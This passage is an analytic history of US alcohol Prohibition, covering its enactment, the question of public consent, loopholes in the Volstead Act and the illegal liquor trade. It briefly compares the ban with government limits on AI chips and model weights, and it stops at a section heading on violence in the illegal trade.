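# United States alcohol Prohibition as a case of rules lacking consent, and what it implies for limits on AI

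## What consent to a law means, and what the Eighteenth Amendment banned

Prohibition was the nationwide ban on making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks in the United States, in force from January 1920 to December 1933. It rested on the Eighteenth Amendment to the Constitution and the National Prohibition Act of 1919, usually called the Volstead Act after Andrew Volstead, the Minnesota congressman who managed it in the House of Representatives. Supporters of the ban were called drys, and opponents were called wets.

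A constitutional amendment is the hardest kind of law to make in the United States. Two-thirds of each house of Congress must propose it, and three-quarters of the states must then ratify it. The states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment thirteen months after Congress proposed it. Yet while it was in force, millions of people went on drinking, and many of the officials and jurors needed to enforce it gave little help. It was repealed within fourteen years of taking effect, and it remains the only amendment ever repealed. The case raises the question of how a rule with so much formal support could meet so much evasion.

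The dates of proposal, ratification and repeal in this list come from *Eighteenth Amendment* (2022), a chapter of the annotated Constitution that the Government Publishing Office prints.

- December 18, 1917: Congress proposes the Eighteenth Amendment.
- January 16, 1919: the thirty-sixth of the forty-eight states approves it, which completes ratification.
- October 28, 1919: Congress passes the Volstead Act over President Woodrow Wilson's veto.
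- January 17, 1920: the ban takes effect.
- February 1933: Congress proposes the Twenty-first Amendment, to repeal the Eighteenth.
- March 1933: Congress permits the sale of weak beer.
- December 5, 1933: ratification of the Twenty-first Amendment ends the national ban.

### Three senses of consent

Consent to a law can mean enactment, acceptance or cooperation. A law is enacted when those whose votes count under the constitution vote for it. It is accepted when the people it binds think it rightful and mostly obey it without force. It has cooperation when those needed to enforce it help to do so. For Prohibition they included state governments, police and juries, and in other fields they can include firms and foreign governments. As a constitutional amendment, Prohibition had the strongest form of enactment in American law. How much acceptance and cooperation it had must be judged from evidence,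 and both varied from place to place and from year to year.

Political theorists have drawn similar distinctions, usually when discussing legitimacy. In *The Legitimation of Power*, Beetham (1991) considers power legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, rulers and ruled share beliefs that justify those rules, and the ruled show consent through actions such as voting or swearing an oath. He calls power that breaks the rules illegitimate. Rules that lack support in shared beliefs have a "legitimacy deficit", and "delegitimation" occurs when people withdraw their consent, through anything from non-cooperation to militant opposition. In these terms, Prohibition was never illegitimate, but it had a legitimacy deficit and later underwent delegitimation.

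Beetham's scheme does not fit Prohibition perfectly, because he wrote about whole systems of power rather than single laws. The public can stop accepting one statute while still accepting the government that made it. An opponent of Prohibition in the 1920s might vote, pay taxes and respect the Supreme Court while buying gin from a bootlegger.

Whether a rule is rightful is a separate question from whether people believe it is, since many people may resent a ban that does a great deal of good or support an unjust law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes a descriptive concept of legitimacy from a normative one. The descriptive concept, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, concerns what people believe about authority, while the normative concept measures authority against some standard of justification. *Legitimacy and the Constitution*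 (Fallon 2005) divides legitimacy in American constitutional law into legal, sociological and moral kinds. *Originalism and Legitimacy* (2020), discussing Fallon's work, notes that an observer can call a legal system sociologically legitimate without endorsing it. Similarly, a historian can report that many New Yorkers thought Prohibition was an outrage without deciding whether they were right.

Beetham thinks Weber's followers were wrong to reduce legitimacy to what people believe. If only belief mattered, he argues, we would have to blame the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 on poor public relations. He prefers to look at public evidence: the law, the society's current values, and what people do. This approach also suits the 1920s, because scientific opinion polling did not yet exist and much of the argument has to rest on votes, verdicts and arrests.

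John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher who made consent the test of rightful government, applied that test both to the founding of an authority and to its later performance. John Rawls called these "originating consent" and "joining consent". Ratification in 1919 looks like originating consent, but it could not settle what people would think of the ban once they had lived under it.

### Why acceptance matters to enforcement

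A simple model shows where acceptance does its work. A person breaks a rule when

b > p × F + m

Here b is the gain from breaking the rule, p the chance of punishment, F the penalty, and m the person's own unwillingness to break the rule, with b, F and m measured in money. Legislators set F by statute, but p depends on budgets and on the willingness of police to investigate, witnesses to talk and jurors to convict. Accepting the rule raises m.

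Punishment protects a rule best when most people would keep it anyway, as an example with invented numbers shows. If one million people break a rule each year and the authorities punish 5% of them, the courts handle 50,000 cases. If thirty million people break it, punishing 5% would mean 1.5 million cases. Should the courts still be able to handle only 50,000, p drops to one in 600, or about 0.17%. For a penalty of $1,000, the expected cost of a breach (p × F) then falls from $50 to about $1.67. Someone with no scruples who stands to gain $20 will obey in the first situation but not in the second. To get back to $50, the state would have to expand its courts thirtyfold or raise the penalty to $30,000. Jurors who think a penalty savage may refuse to convict, which lowers p again.

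*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) quotes Beetham making the same point about governments in general. A government that has lost its legitimacy has to use much more coercion, which is expensive, and it can collapse very fast because force is its only remaining defence.

Much of the evidence that m is large in real life comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) summarizes his finding that people comply because they regard authorities and procedures as proper, and not only because the outcomes benefit them. They accept even decisions that go against them more readily when the authorities explain themselves and show neutrality and respect. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) also treats greater compliance as a major effect of legitimacy. In its model, people first feel obliged to obey the authorities and then actually comply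 with their rules.

Tyler's finding makes the American case harder to explain. If people respond to proper procedure, an amendment should have raised m a good deal. Either many Americans did not think the drys had won fairly, or they respected the procedure but not enough to outweigh b.

The political scientist Margaret Levi supplied another part of the explanation in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), a study of taxation that starts with republican Rome. She calls paying taxes "quasi-voluntary compliance" because people choose to pay, but the state punishes those it catches not paying. People go on choosing to pay as long as they expect others to pay and the state to keep its side of the bargain. Keeping its promises makes a government trustworthy, and according to Levi's *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (2019), this trustworthiness accounts for much of the variation in when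 and why citizens comply. *Legitimating beliefs*, also by Levi, reports survey evidence from a range of African countries that links effective government and fair procedure to people's willingness to defer to the tax authorities.

If Levi is right, a person's m falls when their neighbours start to cheat. Thirty million violators would then lower p by swamping the courts and lower m by showing everyone else that the rule is widely broken, which would lead to more violations.

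Levi's evidence is mostly about taxes, so it should be applied to Prohibition with caution. Taxpayers get roads and schools in return, while a moderate drinker who gave up beer in 1920 got, at best, fewer drunks in the street, and may not have thought that was worth it. The model also doesn't prove that lack of acceptance ended the ban. A government can keep an unpopular rule for a long time if b is small or p is high, so a small enforcement budget or an economic slump might explain the failure just as well as public resentment does.

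### What the law banned and what it left alone

The first section of the Eighteenth Amendment prohibited the "manufacture, sale, or transportation of intoxicating liquors" within the United States, and their import and export, "for beverage purposes", starting one year after ratification. The second section gave Congress and the states "concurrent power" to enforce the ban, and the third set a seven-year deadline for ratification. The amendment did not ban drinking or define "intoxicating".

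Congress defined "intoxicating liquors" in the Volstead Act (*National Prohibition Act*, 1919) as any drink with 0.5% alcohol or more by volume, which included beer and wine as well as spirits. Many Americans had understood the term to mean distilled spirits, and the low limit surprised them. By Levi's reasoning this was a poor start, because people who thought they had agreed to a ban on whiskey had also lost their beer, and could fairly feel that the state had not kept its side of the agreement.

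The Act went further than the amendment by restricting possession. Section 3 forbade anyone to possess liquor except as the Act authorised, but section 33 allowed people to keep it in their own homes for themselves, their families and genuine guests. In a dispute, the owner had to prove that he had acquired it lawfully. This exception mostly protected people who had been able to stock up before January 1920. According to the encyclopedia entry *National Prohibition Act (1919)*, Congress allowed such stocks over the objections of the Anti-Saloon League, the leading dry lobby. The Act was less clear about buying. Section 3 did not list it among the forbidden acts, but section 6 required a permit for it unless a doctor had prescribed the liquor. The Act did not make drinking an offence, but Congress directed that its provisions be read liberally so that "the use of intoxicating liquor as a beverage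 may be prevented". Congress planned to prevent drinking by cutting off the supply rather than punishing drinkers.

Several lawful channels stayed open:

- Physicians with a permit could prescribe up to a pint of spirits for a patient in any ten days.
- Rabbis, priests and ministers could obtain wine for religious rites.
- Manufacturers could use alcohol in medicines, toiletries and flavouring extracts that were unfit to drink, and a separate part of the Act licensed plants for industrial alcohol.
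- Brewers could make full-strength beer if they brought it below 0.5% before it left the factory; the result was "near beer".
- Households could make "nonintoxicating cider and fruit juices" for their own use, and in that clause Congress attached no percentage to the word "nonintoxicating".

Volstead knew he was compromising. He said he had put in as much alcohol as Congress would stand for, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *National Prohibition Act (Volstead Act)*. Bootleggers and their customers later used nearly all of these loopholes.

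The penalties fell mainly on the trade. For a first offence of making or selling liquor, a court could impose a fine of up to $1,000, about two-thirds of a median family's yearly income, or up to six months in prison. A repeat offender faced a fine of $200 to $2,000 and between one month and five years in prison. Judges could close the premises for a year, and officers who caught anyone transporting liquor had to seize the vehicle. So F was substantial for a seller. Congress did much less to raise p. It appropriated $2.1 million for nationwide enforcement in the fiscal year to June 1920, and it barred search warrants for private dwellings unless someone sold liquor there or used part of the house for business. For a person drinking quietly at home, p × F was close to zero, so m was almost the only deterrent.

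### The comparison with AI

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations used to train and run AI models. A training run is the long computation, on many chips at once, that produces a model's weights. The weights are the file of numbers that holds what the model has learned, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

Limits on these objects are comparable to Prohibition because they also restrict the supply of something many people want, and because lawmakers need chip makers, data-centre operators, customs officers and foreign governments to help enforce them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022 without anything like a constitutional amendment, so even when enacted, these rules had less consent behind them than Prohibition did in 1920.

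AI chips, model weights and training runs differ physically from liquor and from one another. Anyone with grapes and a cellar could make wine, but advanced chips can't be made at home. A weights file is easier to smuggle than whiskey was, because someone can send a copy across a border over the internet and keep the original. The largest training runs need whole data centres, which few organisations can afford, so an enforcement agency would have to watch a handful of possible violators instead of thirty million.

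## How the ban was enacted, 1851–1920

The campaign against drink began in the 1820s, when Protestant clergymen urged Americans to give up spirits as a matter of conscience. By 1835 about 1.5 million people in a country of 13 million had promised to do so, according to Aaron and Musto (1981) in *Alcohol and Public Policy*. Consumption of whiskey and rum fell by at least half between 1820 and 1850. The temperance societies probably contributed, although habits were changing for other reasons too. Many reformers still found persuasion too slow. They had also come to believe that even moderate drinking led to drunkenness, so they wanted to end all drinking.

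In 1851 Maine banned the manufacture and sale of "spiritous or intoxicating liquors", and about a dozen states copied the law within four years. Some sellers in Maine charged a high price for a pickle or a wedge of cheese and added a free drink, because the law didn't cover gifts. Connecticut's governor blamed the failure of his state's law on attorneys and enforcement officers who used it to make money. Of the thirteen states with a ban in 1855, only five still had one in 1863. Bad enforcement was not the only reason, since reformers had turned to other causes as the Civil War approached. But like the later national ban, these laws were enacted without much cooperation.

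The movement revived after the Civil War. In the winter of 1873, women in Ohio knelt and prayed in the street outside saloons to shut them down, and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union grew out of their protests the following year. Under Frances Willard it also worked for women's rights, prison reform and kindergartens. Its widest influence was in schools. By 1901 every state required lessons in "Scientific Temperance", according to Skeptic magazine's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* Children learned, among other things, that alcohol burns the skin off the throat. Teachers tended to think the lessons were neither scientific nor temperate. Many of the people who later voted for state bans had sat through these lessons, and although their votes were genuine, some of their beliefs about alcohol were false.

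These efforts produced few laws. Supporters of prohibition fought for statewide bans in three-quarters of the states during the 1880s but had won only six by 1890. The Prohibition Party won about 270,000 votes in 1892. Four years later it split over whether to campaign for other reforms, such as women's suffrage and public ownership of the railroads. The members who wanted to campaign only against liquor kept control, and the party's vote fell by more than half.

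### The Anti-Saloon League's method

The Anti-Saloon League, founded in 1893, campaigned only on liquor and ran no candidates of its own. It did not ask its members to give up drinking. It organised voters through evangelical Protestant churches, congregation by congregation. Before an election it asked each candidate whether he would vote for the measure it wanted, regardless of his party, his other opinions or his own habits. The League then told its voters to support whoever said yes, and at later elections it rewarded its friends and tried to unseat its enemies. One legislator told a League official that he drank as much as ever but would stand with the League if it supported him.

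This worked because a bloc can decide any contest in which the gap among the other voters is smaller than the bloc. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 voters, 900 vote by party, 460 for the Republican and 440 for the Democrat, which leaves a gap of 20. The other 100 follow the League. If only the Democrat promises to vote dry, he wins by 540 to 460. If only the Republican does, he wins by 560 to 440. If both promise, the district gets a dry legislator whoever wins.

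The method depends on wet voters not doing the same thing. If the Democrat's promise drives more than 40 of his 440 supporters to the Republican, he loses. Brewers and distillers spent heavily on politics, but Kyvig points out in *Repealing National Prohibition* (1979) that drinkers had no organisation of their own to match the League. Most drinkers kept voting for their usual party. A tenth of the electorate could therefore elect a dry legislature even if most other voters mildly disliked the idea.

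According to García-Jimeno (2011), in *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, temperance groups were at first a minority that succeeded by exploiting close competition between Republicans and Democrats. In the South, where Democrats faced little opposition, they used the same tactic in contests within the party. Aaron and Musto think historians can overstate the importance of this tactic. By 1916 there were 23 dry states, and in 17 of them voters had approved the ban by referendum. In a referendum with 1,000 voters, a bloc of 100 has no influence beyond its 100 votes. The referendums are therefore much better evidence of public support than anything a legislature did.

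### From dry counties to a national amendment

The League began with local option, which lets a county or town vote to ban alcohol sales, and moved on to statewide bans once enough territory was dry. According to García-Jimeno, no more than 15% of counties had some form of ban in 1900, and almost 80% had one just before the Eighteenth Amendment. Three states had a statewide ban in 1906 and nine in 1913. By the end of 1917, the number was 26 or 27. The political scientist Beienburg notes that the count depends on the year in which one includes New Mexico.

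The number of dry counties does not show how many people lived in them, however, and "dry" counties often still allowed some alcohol. Only thirteen states, with about a seventh of the population, had what contemporaries called a bone-dry law. The other dry states let residents order a monthly supply from outside the state, make wine or buy beer. Many people could therefore vote to close the saloons without giving up alcohol themselves. Aaron and Musto report that legal consumption of spirits per head rose from 1.47 to 1.60 gallons a year between 1906 and 1917, while the dry area was growing fast.

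The federal courts had kept the mail-order trade open. The Supreme Court allowed states to ban making and selling liquor inside their borders, but in 1890 it held that they could not stop a dealer from importing liquor and selling it in its original package, because only Congress could regulate commerce between states. In 1913 Congress closed most of this gap by passing the Webb-Kenyon Act over President William Howard Taft's veto. The Act banned shipping liquor into a state in violation of that state's law, so each state could still choose how dry to be. Until 1917, a state's ban had rarely been much stricter than its voters wanted. That year the Reed Amendment made it a crime to bring liquor into a dry state even for personal use, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Eighteenth Amendment and National Prohibition, Part 4* (2023) explains.

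In November 1913 the League announced that it would seek a constitutional amendment. According to Kyvig, the main reason was that a bare majority in Congress could pass an ordinary law, but a later majority could repeal it, and drys feared the growing number of immigrants who drank. A bare majority could not repeal an amendment. Congress was also thought to lack the power to ban local production in peacetime. Seeking an amendment also suited the League because the decision would be made in legislatures, where pressure on candidates worked best, and not by a popular vote in every state.

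The federal government's reliance on liquor taxes had been an obstacle to Prohibition. Kyvig reports that the amendment's opponents put these taxes at about a third of federal revenue. According to the National WWI Museum and Memorial, brewers such as Adolphus Busch trusted that the government could not afford to lose the money. Then in February 1913 the states ratified the Sixteenth Amendment, which the League had campaigned for and which allowed a federal income tax. When wets later warned Congress about the lost revenue, drys could point to the income tax as a replacement.

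The House first voted on a prohibition amendment in December 1914. Its supporters, known as drys, won 197 to 190 but needed 258 votes for a two-thirds majority. They gained many seats in the 1916 elections, and in April 1917 the United States entered the First World War.

The First World War weakened the wet side. Many brewers had German names, and anti-German feeling discredited the German-American Alliance, one of the main organisations fighting the ban. In August 1917 Congress stopped the distilling of drinking spirits to save grain, which hurt the distillers, who had already fallen out with the brewers. Drys could also present abstinence as a patriotic sacrifice.

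Historians disagree about how much the war mattered. Kyvig finds it hard to imagine the amendment passing without it, whereas Skeptic gives it a minor role. Drys won 25 referendums between 1914 and 1918, and Aaron and Musto count 16 of them before the United States joined the war, so the movement was already strong. Skeptic adds that the crucial ratification votes came after the fighting ended. But the Ohio legislators who voted in January 1919 had been elected on November 5, 1918, six days before the armistice. The war probably brought forward a victory that was already likely, though the drys might not have reached two-thirds in the House without it.

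### The votes in Congress and the states

Kyvig gives the votes by party:

| Vote | Democrats, yes–no | Republicans, yes–no | Others, yes–no | Total | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, August 1, 1917 | 36–12 | 29–8 | none | 65–20 | 76% |
| House, December 17, 1917 | 141–64 | 137–62 | 4–2 | 282–128 | 69% |

García-Jimeno counts one of the Democratic yes votes in the House as Republican. On either count, the two parties split in almost exactly the same proportion, as one would expect if the League's appeal did not depend on party. The House majority was large, but the amendment needed 274 of the 410 votes and would have failed if nine supporters had changed sides.

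Some lawmakers who voted for the amendment did not want the ban. American Heritage's *1917 Seventy-five Years Ago* describes wet lawmakers who voted yes because they were certain the states would reject it. Opponents in the Senate had also insisted on a seven-year deadline for ratification, expecting that the drys would never win over another ten states in time. The House Judiciary Committee declined to judge the merits of Prohibition and told members that popular support obliged them to submit the question to the states. A yes vote could therefore reflect support for the ban, a wish to leave the decision to the states, or a mistaken belief that the states would reject it.

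The House debated the amendment for a single day. Several members doubted that anyone could enforce a ban in places where most people opposed it, and they warned of an illegal liquor trade. In the Senate, Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts had predicted wide disobedience, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Eighteenth Amendment and National Prohibition, Part 5* (2023). Supporters of the ban answered that every criminal law was broken by some people and that public opinion would make this one enforceable. Both sides understood that the ban would depend on public acceptance, but they disagreed about how widely people accepted it.

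The states approved the Eighteenth Amendment faster than either side had expected. Nebraska became the thirty-sixth state to ratify it on January 16, 1919, and all of the 48 states except Connecticut and Rhode Island eventually did.

### Whether the public had consented by 1919

Supporters of Prohibition could point to a long public argument, large majorities in Congress and nearly unanimous ratification by the states. There was no national referendum, so the best remaining evidence of public support comes from state votes on prohibition. Kyvig found that 23 states held such votes in the five years before ratification. Voters in 18 of them approved some degree of prohibition, by majorities that ran from 52% in Colorado to 76% in Wyoming. Ohio voters rejected it twice before approving it. Voters in Iowa and Vermont narrowly rejected it, and only those in California and Missouri repeatedly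 did so by wide margins. Kyvig concludes that liquor bans had broad support in the 1910s.

The conclusion is reasonable for bans in general, but it does not settle whether most Americans wanted this one. The other 25 states held no statewide vote in those years, and campaigners tend to call votes where they expect to win. Many of the measures put to a vote were also mild. The electorate excluded many of the people the ban would bind. Most Black southerners could not vote, and García-Jimeno notes that white southern Democrats saw Prohibition partly as a way to control them. Women could vote only in some states, which may have reduced the dry vote, since middle-class women were among the drys' keenest recruits.

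Wets also objected to the makeup of the legislatures that ratified the amendment. Many gave rural districts more seats than their population warranted, and the countryside was generally drier than the cities. Suppose a state has six rural districts of 60,000 people each and four city districts of 160,000, and each district elects one member. The rural districts contain 36% of the people but elect 60% of the members, so they can ratify an amendment without any city votes.

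It is hard to know how much the unequal districts mattered. They cannot explain the referendum wins, because a referendum counts every vote equally. Aaron and Musto also cite the historian Jack Blocker's work on referendums in rural states, in which class was more closely related to support for prohibition than rural residence was. Prohibition was therefore not simply a case of farmers forcing sobriety on the cities, even though the legislatures probably did exaggerate the dry majority.

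Ohio allows a direct comparison between legislators and voters. In November 1918 Ohioans narrowly adopted a state ban. At the same election they voted, by 508,282 to 315,030, to give themselves the right to review their legislature's decisions on federal amendments. In January 1919 the legislature ratified the Eighteenth Amendment by 20 to 12 in the state senate and 85 to 29 in the house. Opponents petitioned for a referendum, and in November the voters rejected ratification by 479 votes out of a million. Three-quarters of the house had supported an amendment that half the voters opposed. Overrepresented rural districts may account for some of that gap, but the League's method would have produced a gap even in perfectly equal districts.

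Ohioans voted on three other liquor questions the same day. They rejected a law to enforce prohibition, as the Evening Post's *Prohibition in U.S.A* (1919) reported, but the drys won the other two. The figures below come from Ballotpedia's *Ohio 1919 ballot measures* and, for the state ban, its *Ohio Repeal State Alcohol Prohibition Initiative (1919)*.

| Question, November 4, 1919 | Dry votes | Wet votes |
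|---|---|---|
| Should Ohio's ratification of the Eighteenth Amendment stand? | 499,971 | 500,450 |
| Should Ohio repeal its own ban? | 496,876 | 454,933 |
| Should Ohio allow drinks of up to 2.75% alcohol? | 504,688 | 474,907 |

The dry vote barely changed across these three questions, while the wet vote was about 45,000 higher on ratification than on repeal of the state ban. The totals don't show how individuals voted, but the most likely explanation is that some Ohioans who opposed the national amendment were content to leave the state dry, or at least did not bother to vote for repeal. Ohio was almost evenly divided in 1919, and some of the opposition was to a national rule rather than to prohibition itself.

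The referendum had no legal effect. George Hawke, a Cincinnati lawyer who supported Prohibition, had sued to stop Ohio's secretary of state, Harvey Smith, from spending public money on it. In *Hawke v. Smith* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Hawke. Article V of the Constitution requires ratification by state "legislatures" or by conventions, and the justices held that a legislature meant an elected body of representatives. They reasoned that a legislature ratifying an amendment uses a power granted by the federal Constitution rather than making state law, so Ohio could not also require its voters' approval. The framers had assumed that representative assemblies "would voice the will of the people".

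Wets had planned to seek referendums in other states if Ohio's stood. But by Kyvig's count 44 legislatures had ratified by early 1919, so the amendment could have lost eight of them and survived. The ruling probably hurt the ban's reputation more than it hurt its opponents' chances. The humorist Will Rogers wrote that "Ohio was voted wet by the people and dry by their misrepresentatives." He was wrong about the state's own ban, which the people had just voted to keep, and a year later they approved a law to enforce it. But Kyvig thinks the impression lasted, and that people forgot the earlier referendums and remembered that the only popular vote on the amendment itself had gone against it.

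Six days after *Hawke*, the Supreme Court rejected broader challenges to the Eighteenth Amendment in the *National Prohibition Cases*. It also ruled that the states' "concurrent power" to enforce the ban did not include a power to defeat it. In one of the challenges, Elihu Root, a former secretary of state representing a New Jersey brewer, had argued that the amendment was really an ordinary law placed in the Constitution. An amendment giving Congress the power to ban liquor would have left the decision to later majorities. This one imposed the ban itself, so thirteen states could keep it in force however unpopular it became. Even a colleague on Root's side thought his legal case was weak, and it was, but it was stronger as an account of consent because the League had chosen an amendment precisely so that voters could not easily reverse the ban.

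Surprise over the Volstead Act's 0.5% alcohol limit is also evidence against public consent. According to Skeptic, brewers had expected to keep selling beer of moderate strength, and some voters had meant to discipline other people's drinking but found that the ban covered their own. Yet there had been warnings. The day after the House vote, UPI (1917) reported that members had defeated every attempt to exempt light wines and beer. Federal officials had already used the 0.5% standard to enforce the wartime ban, and Ohioans turned down a chance to approve weak beer. The limit did surprise some people, but a careful newspaper reader could have expected it.

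The evidence suggests that by 1919 a ban on saloons and spirits had majority support in much of the country. It does not establish that most Americans accepted a national ban on beer and wine, and there are good reasons to doubt that most people did in the big cities and in states such as California.

### Gusfield's symbolic crusade

In *Symbolic Crusade* (1963), the sociologist Joseph Gusfield offered a reason why people might support a ban without much interest in obeying or enforcing it. He described temperance as the campaign of a middle class that was losing social standing and wanted public recognition for its way of life. He called such issues "symbolic rather than instrumental", meaning that supporters valued the law more for the standards it honoured than for its effects. On this view, the Eighteenth Amendment achieved its main purpose on the day it passed, by declaring sobriety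 respectable and drinking deviant, and enforcement made little difference. Gusfield used this idea to explain why the Volstead Act had so many loopholes.

Aaron and Musto accept that the ban had symbolic value, but they object to treating the drys' stated aims as a cover for something else. The drys wanted to close saloons and reduce drunkenness, and they spent decades testing ways to do it. They watched South Carolina try a state monopoly on liquor sales from 1893 to 1907, and when corruption ruined it they concluded that half measures did not work. Aaron and Musto also offer another explanation for the loopholes, which is that many drys saw drinkers as victims of the trade and expected the appetite for alcohol to fade once the saloons were gone. Drys also hesitated to search private homes or interfere with businesses that used industrial alcohol.

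The League's behaviour before 1917 favours Aaron and Musto's account. The drys spent years fighting over mail-order shipments before the Webb-Kenyon Act, which they had little reason to do if they wanted only a symbol. Gusfield's account fits some voters better than it fits the League. A man who voted to close the saloons and then ordered whiskey by post supported a public standard without accepting it as a rule for himself. Most state laws before 1920 let him do both.

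## The illegal trade and its violence, 1920–1933

Before 1920 a drinker in a dry state could usually get liquor from a wet one. The Volstead Act ended this by making every state dry. Sellers then had to smuggle liquor in, make it secretly, or take it from the supplies the Act still allowed for medicine, religion and industry.

Nobody kept accounts for the whole trade, but an estimate of spirits consumption helps in judging the size of each part. *From Prohibition to Regulation* (Levine and Reinarman, 1991), using a 1932 study by the economist Clark Warburton, estimates that people aged fifteen or over drank an average of 2.1 gallons of spirits each in 1925. The country had about 80 million people of that age, so the total was roughly 170 million gallons.

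### Where the liquor came from

Some of the illegal liquor came by sea. Foreign ships anchored just outside American waters and sold it to the owners of fast boats, who landed it at night. New Yorkers called the best-known anchorage Rum Row. Until 1924, the ships had to stay only three miles out. That year Britain agreed to let the Coast Guard search British vessels within an hour's sailing of the coast, which made the run to shore longer and riskier.

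The Canadian border was harder to watch. Owens (2009), in *Are underground markets really more violent?*, cites Canadian trade figures showing that whiskey cleared for export to the United States rose from 665,000 gallons in 1925 to 1.2 million in 1928. Smuggling from Canada was therefore still growing late in the decade, but the 1928 total was less than 1% of the spirits Americans were drinking, by Warburton's estimate. The true amount was higher, because exporters could declare a false destination. Even ten times as much would have met only about 7% of demand, and most of the rest must have come from inside the country.

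Industrial alcohol was one of the largest domestic sources of illegal liquor. American distilleries made 187 million gallons of spirits in 1912 and 203 million in 1926, when almost nobody could lawfully sell spirits for drinking. Aaron and Musto attribute most of the increase to legitimate demand, above all for antifreeze. The number of cars and trucks tripled between 1919 and 1926, and many more of them had closed bodies, so they could be driven in winter. But bootleggers took a good part of the alcohol. In a typical fraud, a distiller sold, say, 10,000 gallons to a perfume maker with a valid permit. The perfume maker turned a little of it into cologne and sent the rest to bootleggers. He then shipped the cologne to a friendly wholesaler, known as a cover house, which paid a bill for a much larger quantity so that the records matched. Prohibition agents had no authority to trace the alcohol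 beyond the distiller's first sale.

Emory Buckner, the federal prosecutor in Manhattan, told Congress that 60 million gallons of industrial alcohol went into drink in 1925. If that alcohol was nearly pure, it would have made about 130 million gallons of liquor at ordinary strength, or about three-quarters of all the spirits in Warburton's estimate. That share seems too high, given how many other sources there were. Aaron and Musto also distrust Buckner's figure because he probably wanted a bigger enforcement budget, but they think even the lower estimates point to systematic fraud.

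Medicinal whiskey was a small source of alcohol overall, but a patient with an obliging doctor could lawfully get a pint every ten days. That is about four and a half gallons a year, enough to drink more than twice as much as the average adult. Some people posed as rabbis to get sacramental wine for congregations that did not exist. Sacramental wine cannot have been a large part of the trade, because wine of every kind supplied only about a seventh of the alcohol Americans drank in 1925.

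Most wine was homemade. The clause that let households make "nonintoxicating" fruit juice created a boom for California's grape growers. They sold bricks of concentrate with a label warning buyers not to leave the dissolved brick in a cupboard for twenty days, because it would turn into wine. Fiorello La Guardia, then a New York congressman, sent his constituents instructions for making wine and advised them not to sell it. Aaron and Musto report that vineyard acreage grew by 700% in five years. Warburton estimated that wine drinking rose by only about 65%, so the acreage figure is probably exaggerated, even allowing for the years new vines take to bear fruit. Home brewers could buy malt and hops in specialist shops, and the big grocery chains advertised hoses, gauges and bottle-capping machines.

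Commercial beer came partly from near-beer plants, because agents could not tell how much of each batch had had its alcohol removed. Some brewers secretly piped the untreated beer into bootleggers' vats.

Illegal stills needed no permit and no border crossing. Bootleggers placed small ones in city apartments and regularly collected the liquor. The tenants earned an income, and the bootleggers had little to lose in any one raid. The Volstead Act's limits on searching homes protected this system. Sellers relied more on stills as the Coast Guard made the sea route harder and the Treasury later tightened its permits for industrial alcohol. Enforcement could make one source more expensive, but sellers could switch to others.

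### Denatured alcohol

Since 1906 the federal government had let manufacturers use alcohol without paying the liquor tax if it was first denatured, or made undrinkable. Other countries did the same. Some additives only tasted foul, but others were poisonous. The most important poison was methanol, or wood alcohol, which the body turns into formic acid. A small dose can blind a person, and a larger one can kill.

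After 1920 the government used denaturing to protect the ban as well as the tax. Bootleggers hired chemists to distil the poison out, but methanol boils at 65°C and drinking alcohol at 78°C, and a crude still does not separate them well. At the start of 1927 the Treasury required more methanol in the most common formula. Officials knew people were drinking it. Wets accused the government of murder, and drys answered that anyone who drank industrial alcohol had chosen the risk.

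The number of deaths from poisoned alcohol is uncertain. Popular histories often blame the government's poison for 10,000 or more. Aaron and Musto dismiss stories of poisoned drinkers as largely a legend spread by the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment. This was the leading repeal group, and 800 journalists and cartoonists helped it. Aaron and Musto cite census statistics in which deaths from wood or denatured alcohol peaked at 369 in 1920 and then stayed at almost the same rate.

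If that rate had held for all fourteen years, the total would have been about 5,000. The census did not yet cover every state, so the national total must have been higher. It could have reached 10,000 if doctors missed many of the deaths or if the rate rose later. Both are possible, because a doctor could easily have attributed a poisoned drinker's death to alcoholism, and Aaron and Musto took their figures from a book published in 1927, too early to show the stronger formula's effects.

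Their comparison also starts in 1920, when Prohibition was already in force for nearly the whole year, so a flat rate after that cannot show whether the ban increased poisoning. It is evidence against the idea that poisoning grew steadily worse in the early 1920s.

In 1931 the Wickersham Commission, which President Hoover had appointed to study law enforcement, reported that wealthy people could generally get pure liquor while poorer drinkers risked poisoning. The commission thought that workers resented this. Poor drinkers had good reason to doubt that the law treated them fairly.

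### Why bootleggers preferred spirits

A gallon of whiskey is about as hard to hide as a gallon of beer but contains roughly ten times as much alcohol. Suppose bribes, lookouts and lost cargo cost a seller a dollar for every gallon delivered. That adds $20 per gallon of pure alcohol to beer at 5% alcohol, but only $2 to whiskey at 50%. Legal sellers don't have these costs, so a ban makes beer more expensive relative to spirits even if the police treat every drink alike. In 1928 a quart of whiskey sold for about nine times as much as a quart of beer, which made whiskey a much better cargo.

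Warburton's figures fit this reasoning. He estimated that beer consumption per head fell by about 70% between 1911–14 and 1927–30, while spirits consumption rose by about 10%. The table shows how much of Americans' alcohol came from each drink, calculated from Levine and Reinarman's figures. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Year | Spirits | Wine | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 33% | 4% | 63% |
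| 1925 | 64% | 14% | 21% |
| 1930 | 60% | 13% | 27% |
| 1935 | 47% | 7% | 47% |
| 1945 | 35% | 10% | 55% |

The return to beer after repeal is good evidence that the ban caused the shift, because a lasting change in taste would not have reversed so neatly. The 10% rise in spirits is less certain, since it is small and based on estimates of an illegal trade. The "iron law" of drug researchers that bans favour the strongest form of a drug, to which Levine and Reinarman compare the change, is too strong. The Manhattan Institute's *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets*, which looks at bans in many fields, calls it a myth that they necessarily produce more concentrated products. The increase in wine during the 1920s supports this view. Wine is bulky, but people could make it at home with little fear of the police, so the difficulty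 of hiding it hardly mattered.

### Why an illegal trade can become violent

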